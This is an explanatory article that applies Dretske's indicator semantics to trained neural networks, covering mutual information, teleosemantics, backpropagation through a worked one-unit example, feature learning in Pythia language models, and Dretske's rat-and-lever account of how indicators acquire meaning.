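# Indicator semantics in trained neural networks: how learned activations come to represent

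## What separates carrying information from representing?

Indicator semantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind about how a physical state comes to be about something else. The American philosopher Fred Dretske worked out most of it in the 1980s. It holds that an internal state represents a feature of the environment when the state came to control some movement or output because it indicates that feature. Artificial neural networks are a natural place to apply the theory. Training feedback changes their internal connections until some internal states vary with features of the input and help to produce the right outputs. Researchers can also inspect and alter all of these states, which they cannot do with a brain. But the theory first needs to distinguish a state that merely varies with a feature from one that represents it.

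Three cases show why the distinction is hard to draw. A tree usually adds one ring a year, so the rings in a stump indicate how long the tree grew. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of two bonded metals bends as the room warms and switches off the heater at a set temperature. In a network that sorts photographs, the activation of one internal component rises when a picture contains a dog. Anyone who knew these regularities could work out the tree's age, the room's temperature or the presence of a dog. But as Martínez (2025) points out in *Mental Representation*, nothing in the tree uses its rings. The thermostat's strip, by contrast, operates a switch, and the network's component affects which label the network produces.

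### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long piece of arithmetic, laid out as layers of simple components, or units. Each unit produces one number, its activation. To get it, the unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, which sets the strength and sign of that connection, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

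A common choice of f turns negative sums into zero and leaves the others unchanged. In a photograph sorter, the first layer holds the brightness of the pixels and the last holds a score for each label, such as "dog" or "car". The hidden layers lie between them, and no one specifies their activations in advance. The designers supply a training set, here photographs with their correct labels, and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

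Units that track recognizable things turn up in the hidden layers of trained networks. The 2020 article *Zoom In*, which traced individual units and connections in image-recognition networks, describes a dog-head detector that no one programmed and that draws on eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

### Information as a change in probability

The weakest relation between such a unit and dogs is a statistical one. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines it in a way that suits tree rings and networks equally well. In the letters used above, C carries correlational information about F when

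P(F | C) ≠ P(F)

that is, when the probability of F given C differs from the probability of F overall. The difference may go in either direction, and C need not cause F or F cause C. It does have to rest on something more than luck. Shea asks for probabilities with a lawful basis, and for a correlation that an organism can exploit, one that extends to new cases for the same underlying reason.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 photographs contain a dog, and that the unit's activation is high for 400 of the dog photographs and 100 of the others. The probability that a photograph contains a dog is 0.5 overall, but it rises to 0.8 (400/500) given a high activation and falls to 0.2 (100/500) given a low one, so both high and low activations carry information about dogs.

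Mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, puts the whole relationship into one figure. For each combination of activation and picture, one compares its actual share of the photographs with the share it would have if the two were independent:

I(C; F) = Σ P(c, f) · log₂ [ P(c, f) / (P(c) · P(f)) ]

| Activation | Picture | Actual share | Share if independent | log₂ of the ratio | Contribution (bits) |
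|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Dog | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.678 | 0.271 |
| High | No dog | 0.10 | 0.25 | −1.322 | −0.132 |
| Low | Dog | 0.10 | 0.25 | −1.322 | −0.132 |
| Low | No dog | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.678 | 0.271 |

The contributions add up to about 0.28 bits. A perfect dog detector would reach 1 bit on these photographs, and a unit unrelated to dogs would score 0.

The formula for mutual information gives the same result with C and F exchanged, so the dogs carry exactly as much information about the unit as the unit carries about the dogs. But an activation can represent a dog without the dog representing the activation, and Martínez lists this asymmetry among the constraints that theorists widely accept. Representation must therefore involve more than mutual information.

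### Dretske's stricter definition

Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* starts from Shannon's theory but departs from it. Mutual information is an average over many signals, whereas Dretske was interested in the information that one particular signal carries, the sort of thing a sentence can state. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, remarks that one can average how much information two family messages contain, but cannot average the news that a grandmother had a stroke with the news that a daughter is getting married.

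A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone, where k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Under this definition, the unit in the table never carries the information that a picture contains a dog, because the probability is only 0.8.

Why insist on certainty? Dretske gives three reasons:

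- **Conjunctions.** With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F (probability 0.91) and the information that s is G (also 0.91) without carrying the information that s is both. If the two are independent, their joint probability is only about 0.83.
- **Copies.** If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A. Dretske's name for this is the xerox principle. With any threshold below 1, a chain of good links can fail from end to end although no single link fails.
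- **Knowledge.** Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red. Dretske sees no reason to say that this person has the information that it is red.

Suppes rejected all of this in *Probability and information*, a commentary in the same journal issue. He argued that a Geiger counter misses some particles and sometimes clicks when there are none, but that it would be absurd to conclude that the experiment conveys no information. He found nothing troubling in the conjunction case, which he considered ordinary probability. He also accepted that information decays as people copy it and pass it on, and noted that they allow for this.

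Dretske made certainty less rare by calculating the probabilities with certain background conditions held fixed. These "channel conditions" include, for example, that the spring in the gauge has not weakened and that no prankster has touched the wires. Dretske concedes that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. That concession weakens his account when it is applied to a trained network, because hidden units commonly give false alarms on ordinary inputs, and one could reach a probability of 1 only by declaring the photographs that cause them abnormal. Suppes has the better argument here, and much later work has taken the same approach. Shea's definition requires only a change in probability, and Martínez explains even Dretske's later notion of indication as the raising of a probability.

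### Why information is too cheap

On either definition, information is common. A person's heart rate carries information about excitement, and green leaves carry information about past sunlight. Language models, networks that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, are a more extreme case. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts lead to different hidden states at the last position, and that this remains true under training. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that, as a result, each full set of last-layer states in a model such as GPT-2 comes from exactly one input text, though computing that text efficiently is difficult.

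Such states therefore satisfy even Dretske's strict condition for every fact about the wording of the prompt. They determine whether the text mentions Paris and whether it contains an odd number of letters. But that is no reason to think that the model represents the number of letters as odd. Even a strict definition of information still counts facts that the model may not represent.

The example also shows that one state can carry information about many things. Dretske noted that a signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. Shea argues that we can't work out which of these things a state represents by picking the one it correlates with most strongly. A brain state usually correlates most strongly with other brain states just before or after it, and an animal may rightly rely on a very weak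 sign of a predator when missing one could mean death.

Representing also differs from carrying information in that it allows for error. Dretske held that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. If a signal carries the information that s is F, then s is F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that if Colleen's spots indicate measles, she has measles, whereas the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" keeps its meaning when she is well. Beliefs, like the sentence, keep their meaning when they are false. Likewise, if the activation in the network represented dogs, it would still mean "dog" when it went high for a fox.

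Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, observe that misrepresentation is possible if a belief has the content p just when the belief and p are positively correlated. They are right about this looser definition. In the table, high activation is positively correlated with dogs, and 100 of the 500 high activations occur without a dog, so those 100 would count as errors. But the same activation is presumably also correlated with fur and with snouts, and each of these gives a different list of errors. Until something selects one correlation, there is no fact about which activations are mistakes. Philosophers call one version of this difficulty the disjunction problem, which is to explain why a state means "dog" rather than "dog or fox".

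### Content, vehicle and function

Philosophers distinguish a representation's content from its vehicle. The content is what the representation is about, and so what would make it correct. The vehicle is the physical or mathematical item that has the content, such as ink on paper, a pattern of firing neurons, or the activation of a unit. Misrepresentation occurs when the vehicle is present but what it represents is not the case. Many philosophers test whether something is a representation by asking whether it can misrepresent.

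An item's function is what it is supposed to do, and this notion offers a way to account for error. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, and a heart that fails to pump still has that function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that this notion of function permits malfunction. Dretske used a map to apply the idea to content. A patch of blue ink on a map means water because its job is to carry that information. If the map-maker makes a mistake, the patch still means water even though it fails to carry that information.

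Correlational theories, which overlap with causal theories, hold that a state is about dogs because dogs cause it, or because a dog is more likely to be present when it occurs. A fox in poor light or a blow to the head can cause the same state, so each theory must separate the causes that fix content from those that do not. In 1977, Dennis Stampe appealed to normal conditions. For example, twelve tree rings mean twelve years of growth, provided that no season was so bad that the tree failed to add a ring. Others have looked to relations among causal laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no agreed solution and notes a recurring danger that the chosen conditions presuppose the notion being explained.

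Teleosemantic theories hold that a representation's content depends on functions, which most of them explain by a history of selection. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau emphasize the systems that use a representation. On Millikan's account, a beaver's tail splash means danger because other beavers respond by diving for cover, which serves its purpose only when there is danger. The splash need not be a very reliable sign of danger to play this role. Dretske's later theory, from 1988, combines correlation and function by holding that a representation has the function of indicating something. A network has no evolutionary ancestors, so any functions of this kind would have to come from its training or its design.

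### Three things researchers mean by "representation"

Machine-learning papers often use the word "representation", but with little of the meaning that the literature above gives it. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), the field sometimes applies it to any intermediate pattern of activation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, defend that usage as a productive way for engineers to talk. In *Use and usability*, a collaboration between philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) usefully map the differences by distinguishing three levels, which they do not rank because different research projects need different ones.

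At Level 1, representing something means carrying information about it. Any non-constant function of the data therefore represents the data, and every hidden layer represents the input. This usage is common in machine learning, where it lets researchers compare encodings without first settling a philosophical dispute. But it provides no basis for calling anything a misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine a person in prism glasses that flip the visual image, who reaches left for an object on the right even though the visual system carries just as much information as before. Level 1 also leaves it unclear why a network should have many layers, because processing can preserve or destroy information about the input but cannot add any.

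Level 2 requires the information to be usable, meaning relevant to some goal and in a format that another part of the system could exploit. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, but extracting it takes much further processing. Later stages put it in a form that a simple weighted sum can read, so on this view the layers add usable information. The standard test is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a feature off the activations. Level 2 also allows for error. If a brain area has the task of finding faces, its response to an electrical outlet is a mistake, whereas at Level 1 the same response would correctly represent "face or outlet". However, these judgments depend on the researcher's assumptions about the task and about which part of the system is likely to use the information. A probe can also succeed on information that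 the system never uses.

At level 3, a state counts as a representation only if it is actually used, meaning that it affects what happens downstream. Researchers establish this through an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the state. For language models, Baker and colleagues say this means showing that changes to internal states predictably alter the output. Misrepresentation then helps explain particular failures. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a hypothetical network that nearly implements an algorithm involving a judgement that two shapes are the same. Where the network departs from the algorithm, part of it can misrepresent two inputs as the same, which may help explain why the network outputs the wrong label.

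Philosophers tend to use "represent" in the Level 3 sense, and some also require that the causal role arose through selection. A machine-learning researcher who reports that a layer "represents" dogs may mean only that a probe can find them there. The philosopher and the researcher can use the word differently without disagreeing about any fact. The problem comes when evidence for one sense is used to support a conclusion in another. Landau and Keren find this problem in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that large models come to share one representational structure because they all approximate the same underlying reality. Its evidence is that the similarities between inputs increasingly match across models. This describes the geometry of activations but doesn't establish what any of the activations are about.

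Researchers seem to feel the gap. Baker and colleagues polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 computational neuroscience conference. Some visitors placed their thinking about representation at a higher level than their publications, and none placed it lower. The poll was informal, conducted with stickers, and its sample was small and self-selected.

Even Level 3 does not establish what a state represents. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small, dark, moving spots and controls the strike at prey. Activity in that region carries information that the frog uses, but biologists still disagree about whether it represents food or small moving things.

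## How does training make internal activations track features and drive outputs?

Before training, a network's weights are random. Its hidden activations already vary with the input, but not in any useful way, and their effects on the output are arbitrary. After training, a unit may respond to dogs and also raise the score for "dog". A single rule for changing weights alters both what the activation varies with and what it does to the output. A network with three weights is enough to show how this works.

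### Gradient descent and backpropagation

Suppose one raised a single weight very slightly and left the others alone. The loss would rise or fall a little. The change in the loss divided by the change in the weight is the slope of the loss for that weight, and the slopes for all the weights together make up the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to its slope:

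Δw = −η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η is the learning rate, a small number the designers choose. The slopes are different at the new weights, so the procedure repeats from there many thousands of times.

Measuring the slopes by nudging one weight at a time would be hopeless in a network with billions of weights, because each nudge would need a fresh run. Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made widely known in 1986, gets all the slopes from one pass forward through the network and one pass back:

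1. **Forward pass.** Feed in an example, compute the activations layer by layer, and store them.
2. **Output error.** Compute an error signal at each output unit. If the loss is half the squared error and the output is a plain weighted sum, the error signal is the target minus the output.
3. **Backward pass.** Take each unit that a hidden unit feeds into, and multiply its error signal by the weight of the connection. Add up these products, then multiply by the slope of the hidden unit's own function f. The result is the hidden unit's error signal.
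4. **Update.** Change each weight by the learning rate times the activation entering it times the error signal at its far end.

For a weight from unit i to unit j, steps 3 and 4 are

δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) · Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ
Δwⱼᵢ = η · δⱼ · aᵢ

where zⱼ is the weighted sum entering unit j, aᵢ is the activation of unit i, and k runs over the units that j feeds.

A positive error signal means that the loss would fall if the unit's incoming sum were higher. The update to a weight is proportional to the product of the activation entering it and the error signal of the unit it feeds. If the activation is zero, the weight had no influence on that output and does not change. In practice, updates are averaged over many examples, so a weight grows when the activation tends to be high on the same examples as the error signal. When both average zero, as they do in the next example, the average product is exactly their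 covariance.

### A network with one hidden unit

In a simple example, a network receives two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The target is x₁, so x₂ is irrelevant. The network has one linear hidden unit with activation h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its output is vh. The loss is half the mean squared error, and the learning rate is 0.5. In Dretske's notation, F is the value of x₁, C is the hidden activation h, and M is the output.

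The weights start at w₁ = w₂ = 0.2 and v = 0.5, so h initially depends equally on both inputs, and its correlation with x₁ is 0.71. The table shows the update that each of the four possible inputs would produce by itself.

| x₁ (target) | x₂ | h | Output | Error | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ | Change in v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.16 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
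| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.16 |
| **Average** | | | | | **+0.225** | **−0.025** | **+0.08** |

In the second row, for instance, multiplying the error of 1 by v = 0.5 gives the hidden unit an error signal of 0.5. The change in w₁ is 0.5 × 0.5 × (+1) = 0.25, and the change in w₂ is −0.25 because x₂ is −1. The outgoing weight v does not change because h is zero.

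After one averaged step, w₁ = 0.425, w₂ = 0.175 and v = 0.58. The correlation of h with x₁ has risen from 0.71 to 0.92, and the loss has fallen from 0.41 to 0.29. Two more steps bring the correlation to 0.99 and the loss to 0.04.

### Recruitment and construction

Let e = x₁ − vh stand for the error, which is the part of the target that the output does not yet explain. With E for the average over examples, the updates are

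Δv = η · E[e · h]
Δwᵢ = η · v · E[e · xᵢ]

These equations are a one-unit version of the ones that *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives for layered networks without the function f.

The equation for v describes recruitment, in which an activation that already indicates something useful gains more control over the output. The outgoing weight grows because h covaries with the unexplained part of the target. The equation for the incoming weights describes how training builds an indicator. The error has a covariance of 0.9 with x₁ and −0.1 with x₂, so w₁ rises and w₂ falls, and h tracks x₁ more closely. The covariance with x₂ is negative because the output already contains a little of x₂, which only adds to the error. If the two inputs had always been equal, the error would have covaried equally with both, and the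 two weights would have changed by the same amount.

Starting from v = 0 isolates recruitment on the first step. Error signals reach the hidden unit only through v, so the unit receives none at first. Only v changes, rising to 0.1, and the correlation of h with x₁ stays at 0.71. On the second step v is no longer zero, so the unit affects the output and construction begins, with the incoming weights moving to 0.249 and 0.199.

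Recruitment alone can make better use of an imperfect indicator by increasing its outgoing weight, but it can't make the indicator more accurate. If w₁ and w₂ stay frozen at 0.2, v settles at 2.5. The output is then exactly right when the two inputs agree and 0 when they differ, and the loss cannot fall below 0.25. In general, with frozen incoming weights, the lowest possible loss here is ½(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation of h with the target.

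In a deeper network, the same weight change can recruit one indicator and help construct another, because a weight between two hidden units is outgoing for one and incoming for the other. For example, the change that recruits a fur detector may also help construct a dog detector. Dretske's account of learning explains how an existing indicator gets a job. If training mostly constructs its indicators, applying his theory to networks also requires an account of states that acquire their accuracy and their job together. Whether gradient descent gives these states a job in the relevant sense is a separate question.

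### Labels, next words and rewards

The error in the example came from a known target. Other kinds of feedback use the same backward pass and differ only in the error signals at the output.

When training examples are labelled, the network usually turns its output scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. The error signal is then 1 − p for the correct label and −p for each of the others, where p is the probability the network gave that label. Each labelled example therefore corrects every output.

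Next-word prediction uses the same formula, with the next token (a word or part of one) as the label. The text supplies the correct answer at every position, so no one has to label anything. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect on the readout, the last set of weights in a language model, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each update pulls the correct token's row towards the current hidden state and pushes the other rows away. This is the same process as recruitment, with the hidden state in place of h.

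Reward is a poorer kind of feedback. The network tries one output and receives a number for it, with no indication of what the right output would have been. In the simplest method, one computes the error signals as if the output tried had been the correct label, then multiplies them by the reward. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.2, "fox" 0.5 and "car" 0.3:

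| Output | Probability | Error signal: label "dog" | Error signal: tried "fox", reward −1 | Average over many tries (reward +1 for "dog", −1 otherwise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.2 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.32 |
| Fox | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.20 |
| Car | 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.12 |

After a single failed try, the rule raises the score for "car" more than the score for "dog". The updates go in the right direction only on average over many tries, and only if the network sometimes tries "dog". Reward training therefore tends to be noisier than training on labels, and its signals, unlike labels, depend on the network's own behaviour.

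In all three kinds of feedback, the error signal depends on what people labelled, wrote or rewarded, not directly on dogs. A dog detector forms only to the extent that these labels, texts and rewards correlate with dogs.

### Can a network learn without changing its hidden activations?

Very wide networks can come close to the version of the example with frozen incoming weights. In what theorists call the lazy regime, the loss falls while the hidden activations hardly change. In the rich regime, also called feature learning, the hidden activations adapt to the task.

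Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* how lazy learning is possible. In a sufficiently wide network, each weight and hidden activation may change by a negligible amount, but together these changes can greatly alter the output. The network behaves almost as if it were fitting a weighted sum of fixed, random features. Whether a network learns this way depends heavily on the scale of its initial weights and of its output. Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learned from two-dimensional inputs to imitate a network with three. When the output was multiplied by 0.1, the incoming weights grew and clustered around the directions that the three-unit network used. With a multiplier of 30, they barely moved, although the loss still fell. A large multiplier amplifies the effect of tiny weight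 changes, so they can correct the output before the hidden units change much.

Both kinds of learning can fit the training examples, but they differ on new ones. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces, one with its first layer frozen. Both fitted the training photographs equally well, but the fully trained network's first-layer weights formed a visible pattern of a pair of glasses, and it made significantly fewer errors on new photographs. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) describes a similar contrast on a task that depends on whether two inputs match. When part of the input range was held out of training, only rich networks gave the right outputs there.

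Real networks lie between the two extremes. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum that depends on the overall scale of the initial weights and their relative scale across layers. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that even a lazy network has meaningful features that evolve during training, if features are defined over its units in aggregate. That may be right, but it makes the network as a whole the vehicle and doesn't support the claim that an individual unit has become an indicator.

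Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved the equations for the one-unit network exactly, for training in infinitely small steps. In the notation of the example, and with one learning rate for both layers, the quantity

v² − (w₁² + w₂²)

stays constant throughout training. (With steps as large as 0.5 it drifts.) It is 0.17 for the start at v = 0.5 and −0.08 for the start at v = 0. When it is large and positive, the incoming weights turn towards the useful input before the strength of the output has changed much. When it is large and negative, the output first becomes as accurate as the existing indicator allows, just as it does with frozen weights, and the indicator improves only later and slowly. So the initial weights decide whether construction or recruitment comes first.

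Kunin and colleagues' solution also shows that "lazy" can be a misleading label. They measure laziness with the neural tangent kernel, a table of how far a training step on one example changes the output on another. When the conserved quantity is large and positive, this table hardly changes, so the one-unit network counts as lazy. Yet over the same period, the hidden unit can go from weakly to perfectly correlated with the target. Checking whether training has constructed an indicator therefore requires looking at the activations themselves.

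Radhakrishnan and colleagues observed something like the slow version in a larger network. They trained it on 500 pictures of aeroplanes and 53 of trucks, each with a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. The network reached nearly 100% accuracy on these pictures before its first layer had learned any feature of the task, but its accuracy on new pictures was only about 80%. With further training, the first layer gave more weight to the star, and accuracy on new pictures rose to 99.38%. The training loss alone would have given little sign that the network had yet to learn its main indicator.

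### Which features does training pick out, and in what order?

Saxe and colleagues give the clearest account of the order. They studied networks with one hidden layer and no function f that learn to list the properties of items. In their small example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Both animals can move, and each item also has its own property: the canary can fly, for example, and the salmon can swim. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, breaks the correlations between items and properties into distinctions, each with a strength s. The distinction between animals and plants has a larger s than the one between birds and fish because it accounts for more of the data.

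If the weights start small and the inputs are uncorrelated, the time that the network takes to learn a distinction is approximately

t ≈ (τ/s) · ln(s/ε)

where τ depends on the learning rate and the number of examples, and ε is the small initial strength. With ε = 0.01, a distinction of strength 4 takes about 1.5τ and one of strength 1 takes about 4.6τ. The reason is visible in the worked example. The change in w is proportional to v, and the change in v depends in turn on w, so growth in either speeds up the other and a strong correlation gets a long head start. A network with no hidden layer lacks this feedback. It learns all the distinctions at roughly the same time.

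This order of learning produces some systematic mistakes during training. In the simulation, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly strengthens at first and then weakens, although the training data never contained a flying salmon. The network learns that the salmon is an animal before it learns that the salmon is not a bird, and it associates flying with animals because one of the two animals is a canary.

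Saxe and colleagues assumed a linear network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues looked for a rule that would cover ordinary ones, and proposed that for each layer

WᵀW ∝ average of ∇f (∇f)ᵀ

The left side combines the layer's weights into a table of how strongly the layer responds to each component of its input and to each pair of components together. On the right, ∇f lists how much the network's output would change with a small change in each component, and the formula averages the products of these sensitivities over the training examples. This average is called the average gradient outer product. In other words, training strengthens a layer's response to whatever the output is most sensitive to.

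In the one-unit network the rule holds trivially, because the two sides differ only by the factor v², so the evidence has to come from larger networks. In networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units, the median correlation between the two sides was above 0.85 across 121 classification tasks. For the first layer on four face-recognition tasks, including smiling and wearing a necktie, it was at least 0.97. Simon and colleagues agree that the rule often makes strikingly accurate predictions, but they call it heuristic and inexact, and as of 2026 they knew of only partial theoretical explanations. The rule is best read as a regularity of trained networks. It does not by itself show what caused the weights to take that form, since a network's sensitivity to an input component depends on those same weights.

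### Following indicators through the training of language models

These theories describe small or simplified networks. To study language models, researchers compare snapshots saved during training. They look mainly at directions, which are weighted combinations of many units. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that rebuilds the activations of several snapshots from one shared dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. The shared dictionary lets researchers follow a single entry through training. The papers call the entries "features", but "detectors" is clearer here because a feature in Dretske's sense belongs to the input.

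Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this method to two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They studied a middle layer in 32 snapshots taken between step 0 and step 143,000. Very early in training, the models learned little more than how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Most of the detectors in the final models began to form only around step 1,000. The directions changed sharply around that point, and those from before it were nearly at right angles to those from after it.

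Some detectors were present in the random weights at step 0, but most of these gradually faded as new ones replaced them. This suggests that training in the middle layers mainly builds new detectors rather than recruiting those that arose by chance. In the first two layers of the smaller model, however, most detectors existed from the start. Ge and colleagues connect this with the simpler work of early layers, which often respond to single tokens. Recruitment may well play a bigger part in those layers.

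More complex detectors tended to appear later in training. Detectors that respond to the preceding token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Those that recognize a repeated sequence, which helps the model continue it, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Across 100 detectors, complexity as scored by a language model correlated only weakly with how late the detector appeared, at 0.31.

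Ge and colleagues tested whether these detectors affect the output, using sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which the verb must agree with a noun further back. Removing a few dozen detectors disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only a few dozen restored it. Detectors for plural nouns formed before those that mark the phrase between the noun and the verb. The tasks were simple, though, and all the models came from one family.

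Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, asked how the causal role of each detector changes. They studied three models of about a billion parameters each, also on agreement between subject and verb. A detector's indirect effect is the change in the model's preference for the correct verb form when one sets the detector to zero. Bayazit and colleagues estimated this at three snapshots and worked out each snapshot's share of the total. In Pythia, the snapshots came after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training:

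| What the detector responds to | Share at 1 billion | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy on the agreement tasks rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, then levelled off. But the detectors behind it kept changing, from ones for particular strings of letters to ones for grammatical categories. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, some detectors that served a single language early on were replaced by ones that worked across several. A network can thus keep the same behaviour while replacing the indicators that produce it. These results depend on people's interpretations of what each detector responds to, and on a gradient-based estimate of the indirect effects, which Bayazit and colleagues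 acknowledge doesn't strictly guarantee a causal relationship.

The detectors in both studies sit in the middle of the network. He and colleagues turned to the readout, where recruitment should be easiest to see. The score of a token is the product of the hidden state h and the token's row of readout weights w, so between two snapshots it changes by

Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term comes from the change in the hidden state, the second from the change in the readout, and the third from the two combined. The same split applies to the first step of the worked example, where the output's dependence on x₁, the product vw₁, rose by 0.1465. Of this, 0.1125 came from the better indicator, 0.016 from the larger outgoing weight, and 0.018 from the two combined.

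He and colleagues found that hidden states can encode a feature well before the readout uses it. By step 512 in the larger Pythia model, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between the two verb forms was still at chance. It remained at chance when the researchers substituted the readout from any other intermediate snapshot. The hidden state at step 512 therefore resembles h in the worked example when v = 0, since it indicates the subject's number but does not yet control the choice of verb. Error signals can shape the hidden states only by passing through the readout, so the hidden states presumably came to carry the subject's number while training improved other predictions.

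In a billion-parameter Pythia model, applying the final readout to hidden states from step 1,000 raised accuracy on agreement from 80% to 92.5%. But when He and colleagues first rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The probe is better evidence than this swap that the information was there before the model could express it.

They also intervened in training, using small models of 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. Each fourfold increase in that rate halved the step at which the typical readout direction peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. The gap between what a probe could find and what the model expressed had closed by step 1,024 at the two higher rates and by step 2,048 at the lowest. The final losses were almost the same. Each setting had only one run. The readout also held about 42% of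 the parameters, compared with about 10% in the billion-parameter Pythia, so the effect may be smaller in larger models.

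## How did Dretske derive meaning from learned indicators?

Dretske set out his theory of recruitment in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), a book about how beliefs can explain behavior that also has a biological explanation. If a man gets up from the sofa and walks to the kitchen, he would say that he wanted a drink and believed there was beer in the fridge. A biologist would say that nerve impulses made his leg muscles contract. If the biologist's account is complete, the man's belief seems to add nothing to the explanation.

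Dretske wanted to keep both accounts, and he wanted the meaning of the belief to affect what the man does. The essay *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes his example of a cause that fails this demanding condition: a soprano's high notes may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the words she sings has no effect on the glass.

### Behaviour as a process with two kinds of cause

When an experimenter lifts a rat's paw, the paw moves but the rat has not done anything. When the rat presses a lever, something inside the rat moves the paw. Dretske therefore identified behaviour with the process in which an internal state C causes a movement M, not with M alone. In *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Ludwig (1993) connects this with the difference between "Why did my arm move?", which is about an event, and "Why did I move my arm?", which seems to be about a process that produced that event.

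Such a process has a triggering cause, which sets it off, and a structuring cause, which made the system such that C leads to M and not to something else. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the difference with a friend's garage door that suddenly opens on a warm day. The triggering explanation is that the rising temperature bent the metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the door's motor. Even a complete physical account of these events would not explain why anyone connected a thermostat to a garage door. The friend may have found that opening the door cools the house, wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or done it as a joke. Dretske later made the same point with a computer in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware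 and programming are its structuring causes.

Nerve impulses can fully explain what triggered the man's walk to the kitchen without explaining why his brain links that internal state to those movements. Dretske proposed that beliefs and desires help explain this link, so the two explanations do not compete.

### The rat and the lever

Dretske's main example is a rat in a box with a lever and a light. Pressing the lever delivers food, but only while the light is on. Learning then goes as follows:

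1. Before training, some internal state C of the rat already indicates that the light is on. It has no effect on the lever.
2. The rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives. Presses in the dark bring nothing.
3. Over many repetitions, C comes to cause the pressing movement M.
4. C now has the function of indicating that the light is on, and so represents the light as being on.

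The third step must explain why this state gained control and others did not. Suppose the rat presses the lever 100 times while exploring, 50 times with the light on and 50 with it off, and a fan runs during half of the presses in each condition. Food follows only the 50 presses made with the light on. The probability that a press brings food is 1 when the light indicator is active, but only 0.5 when the fan indicator is active, the same as for presses in general. The light indicator gains control because of what it indicates. If food had depended on the fan instead, the fan indicator would have gained control.

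Meaning enters the explanation through the structuring cause, since the rat's brain links C to M partly because C indicates the light. Dretske held that C acquires the function of indicating the light when the fact that it indicates the light becomes relevant to explaining the behaviour. C keeps this function even when it fails to perform it. If a reflection from someone's watch later activates C while the lamp is off, the rat presses the lever and C misrepresents the light as being on.

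Dretske regarded such a state as a simple belief, or proto-belief. He borrowed the philosopher Frank Ramsey's idea that a belief is a map "by means of which we steer".

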